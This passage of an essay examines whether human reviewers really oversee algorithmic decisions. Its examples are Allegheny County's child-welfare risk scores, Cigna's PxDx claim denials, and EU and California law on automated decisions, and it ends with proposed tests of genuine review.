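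The last video also shows that feeling responsible is poor evidence of control. Nobody could have saved the drone, yet participants who could choose between useless actions felt more responsible than those who had only one action available. Faas and colleagues warn against giving overseers such "pseudo-choices". They suspect that the option to reject every action was also a pseudo-choice, since participants used it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. A doctor who can only sign a refusal or leave the case undecided may have no more real choice than the participants did.

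### Screeners who resisted a faulty score

The participants were not experts, and no real drone crashed. Trained staff handling real cases have sometimes done better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child having to leave home is high enough, the program marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

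The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the program wrong information. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory", all reports | 66% |
| "Mandatory", but only because of an error | 57% |
| A score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
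| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |

Workers were good at noticing when the program had understated the danger to a child. They investigated these reports about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores. The corrected score can also be wrong about a child, but the outcomes of the investigations support the workers' judgement. When they investigated a report in the 11–15 range whose score was too low, the agency offered the family services more than half the time, compared with 15 percent for other reports in that range.

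They were worse at spotting false alarms. They investigated 57 percent of the reports that the program had wrongly marked as mandatory, only nine percentage points below the rate for all mandatory reports. Investigating these reports was not simply the safer choice, because an investigation can itself harm a family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could see the original records, which were still correct, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the program arrived. The study looked back at past decisions, so it could not test either explanation. Workers who start the job with the program already in place may rely on it more.

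The screeners apparently corrected individual cases without realising that the program was faulty. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have noticed the fault if the screen had shown the information behind each score. The county might also have found it sooner by asking why its staff so often investigated reports with low scores.

### 300,000 refusals in 100 hours

Doctors at the American insurer Cigna reportedly lacked the records and the time the screeners had. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepts for it. If they don't match, a company doctor can refuse payment without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal records showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way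 in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If doctors had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months.

Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, explained that insurers often paid small claims because a review would cost more than the bill. The expense of a proper review had protected patients, and one-click signatures removed that protection. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after receiving a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although his own doctor had used the test to find one. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

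Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company says PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews take place only after patients have received care, so they don't deny anyone treatment. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of that lawsuit continue. Cigna had argued that its doctors review the claims and approve or deny them. The judge took the patients' allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, and found that doctors could not even oversee the system at 1.2 seconds a request. But he dismissed the complaints about PxDx from three of the six patients, because Cigna had produced unchallenged evidence that it had not used the system on their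 claims. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still collecting evidence in August 2026, and trial is set for 30 November 2027.

The two workplaces also had different incentives. Allegheny County investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it introduced the program, so a worker who rejected one recommendation was not costing the county money. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna designed a process in which its doctors were not supposed to check. Automation bias would then be too kind an explanation for the refusals, because it describes people who could have checked and failed to.

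### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide that oversight. An agency usually adopts a program because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions. If they can't, requiring oversight makes a flawed system look safe enough to use and shifts the blame from managers and vendors to the staff.

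Police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a false match by a facial-recognition system. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. In Austria, the public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get, but called it just a "second opinion" when critics objected.

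Some European guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer almost never disagrees with the machine. Green replies that disagreement does not prove that the review is good. To illustrate, suppose a program refuses care to 1,000 people, and 100 of those refusals are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals overturned | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
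| Overturns 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Reads the files and overturns 100 | 80 | 20 | 40 |

The random reviewer and the careful one overrule the program equally often, but the random reviewer nearly doubles the number of mistakes, while the careful one removes more than half of them. An agency that looked only at how often its staff overruled the program could not tell the two apart.

Green's argument is strongest against agencies that offer human review as an excuse for using a program they don't trust. It is weaker as a general claim that reviewers can't help, because he acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception and much of his other evidence is about predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A nurse doesn't have to predict better than a program to notice, by looking at a man or listening to his father, that a form describes him as "not wandering"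 when he cannot walk.

Green wants institutions to justify their systems instead of relying on reviewers. Before using a program, an agency would have to publish its reasons, show evidence that any promised human review works, and win public approval. That would put responsibility on the leaders who choose the system. It would not catch an error in one person's assessment, so the agency would still need someone who could.

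### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The article has exceptions, such as when a national law authorises the decision and includes safeguards. Green argues that an agency can avoid it altogether by having someone rubber-stamp the result.

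The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a company's score could be the real decision about someone's home care if the office nearly always follows it. Judges still have to decide how much reliance meets that test. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025.

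The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, and of AI that ranks emergency patients. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Organisations must give them the training and authority to do so.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The law firm Steptoe and the Slovenian regulator AKOS both give the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. The regulation also relaxed another duty that matters for review. Organisations used to have to ensure their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to support them in learning about it.

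The Act also leaves out programs that only apply rules written entirely by people. A European office with a formula like Nebraska's would probably owe its clients none of these protections, even though such a formula can leave staff with less discretion than a learned prediction does. Article 22 could still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

SB 1120, a California law in force since January 2025, forbids insurers' software to refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. The state already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care on those grounds. The professional must consider the patient's medical history and circumstances, and the treating doctor's recommendation. This is better than requiring only a doctor's signature, but the rule sets no minimum time for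 the review. It also doesn't help people on Medicare Advantage plans, including those that use nH Predict, because federal law governs their coverage.

### A right to a human decision

Some philosophers want to go beyond review and give people a right to have a human make certain decisions about them. John Tasioulas defends this right by arguing that how an institution reaches a decision matters, as well as whether the decision is correct. A human judge can explain a sentence and answer for it, and knows what it is to be at the mercy of other people's judgement. Susienka, who thinks someone must bear the moral weight of a grave decision, supports such a right in at least some cases.

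She names the legal scholar Aziz Huq as another advocate, but his article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) argues against a general right of this kind. Huq points out that human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain, and he would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Such a right would help with errors of prediction, where a patient mainly wants an accurate forecast. It offers less to patient B, who may accept every forecast and still want someone to answer for the weight given to waiting.

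A right to a human decision would do little for patients if the human were a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on the case. If people had to claim the right themselves, many would not know about it or would be too ill to try. When patients A and B are competing for the same liver, the hospital cannot judge A by a formula and B by a surgeon's opinion, even if A is content with the score and B insists on a human decision. A home-care client could have an individual right to a human decision, but patients on a waiting list would need a common procedure that includes human judgement.

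### How to tell whether a review is real

An institution that says its staff make the final decision should be able to prove it. The evidence so far suggests five conditions an outsider could check.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Time | Compare how long staff spend on a case with how long a careful colleague takes to read the file |
| Information | Put known errors into practice files and count how many staff find |
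| Authority | See whether staff can change a result, and whether those who do so suffer for it |
| Reasons | Ask people who lost help whether they know why and what they could dispute |
| Record of overrides | Have someone else re-examine a random sample of accepted and overturned results |

Staff need to see the original records as well as the score, as the Allegheny screeners could. Green cites evidence that people work better with an algorithm if they make a preliminary judgement before seeing its advice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want surgeons to use their model in this way. This takes more time, but it gives the reviewer a basis for disagreeing with the algorithm.

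A reviewer's authority depends on how hard it is to reject the system's decision. If a nurse can accept a cut in care with one click but needs a supervisor's approval and a written justification to reverse it, the office has made acceptance the easy choice. The office could instead require a written reason for either decision. A nurse who accepts the cut could then give that reason to the woman who loses care. If the nurse can't think of a reason, she shouldn't accept the cut.

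The record of overrides matters most for people whose cases nobody questions, because only a change to the formula would correct their hours. If nurses keep restoring hours to clients who cannot turn over in bed, the record will show that the formula needs changing. It should also name whoever is responsible for changing the formula, or nurses will keep correcting the same mistake one client at a time.

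Proper review does not always take much staff time. Suppose a home-care office has 2,000 clients and a program cuts the care hours of 400 of them. If a nurse spends 45 minutes on each case, the reviews take 300 hours, or about a month's work for two nurses. An office that cannot spare that time should tell its clients that the program makes the decision, and name a manager who can change it.
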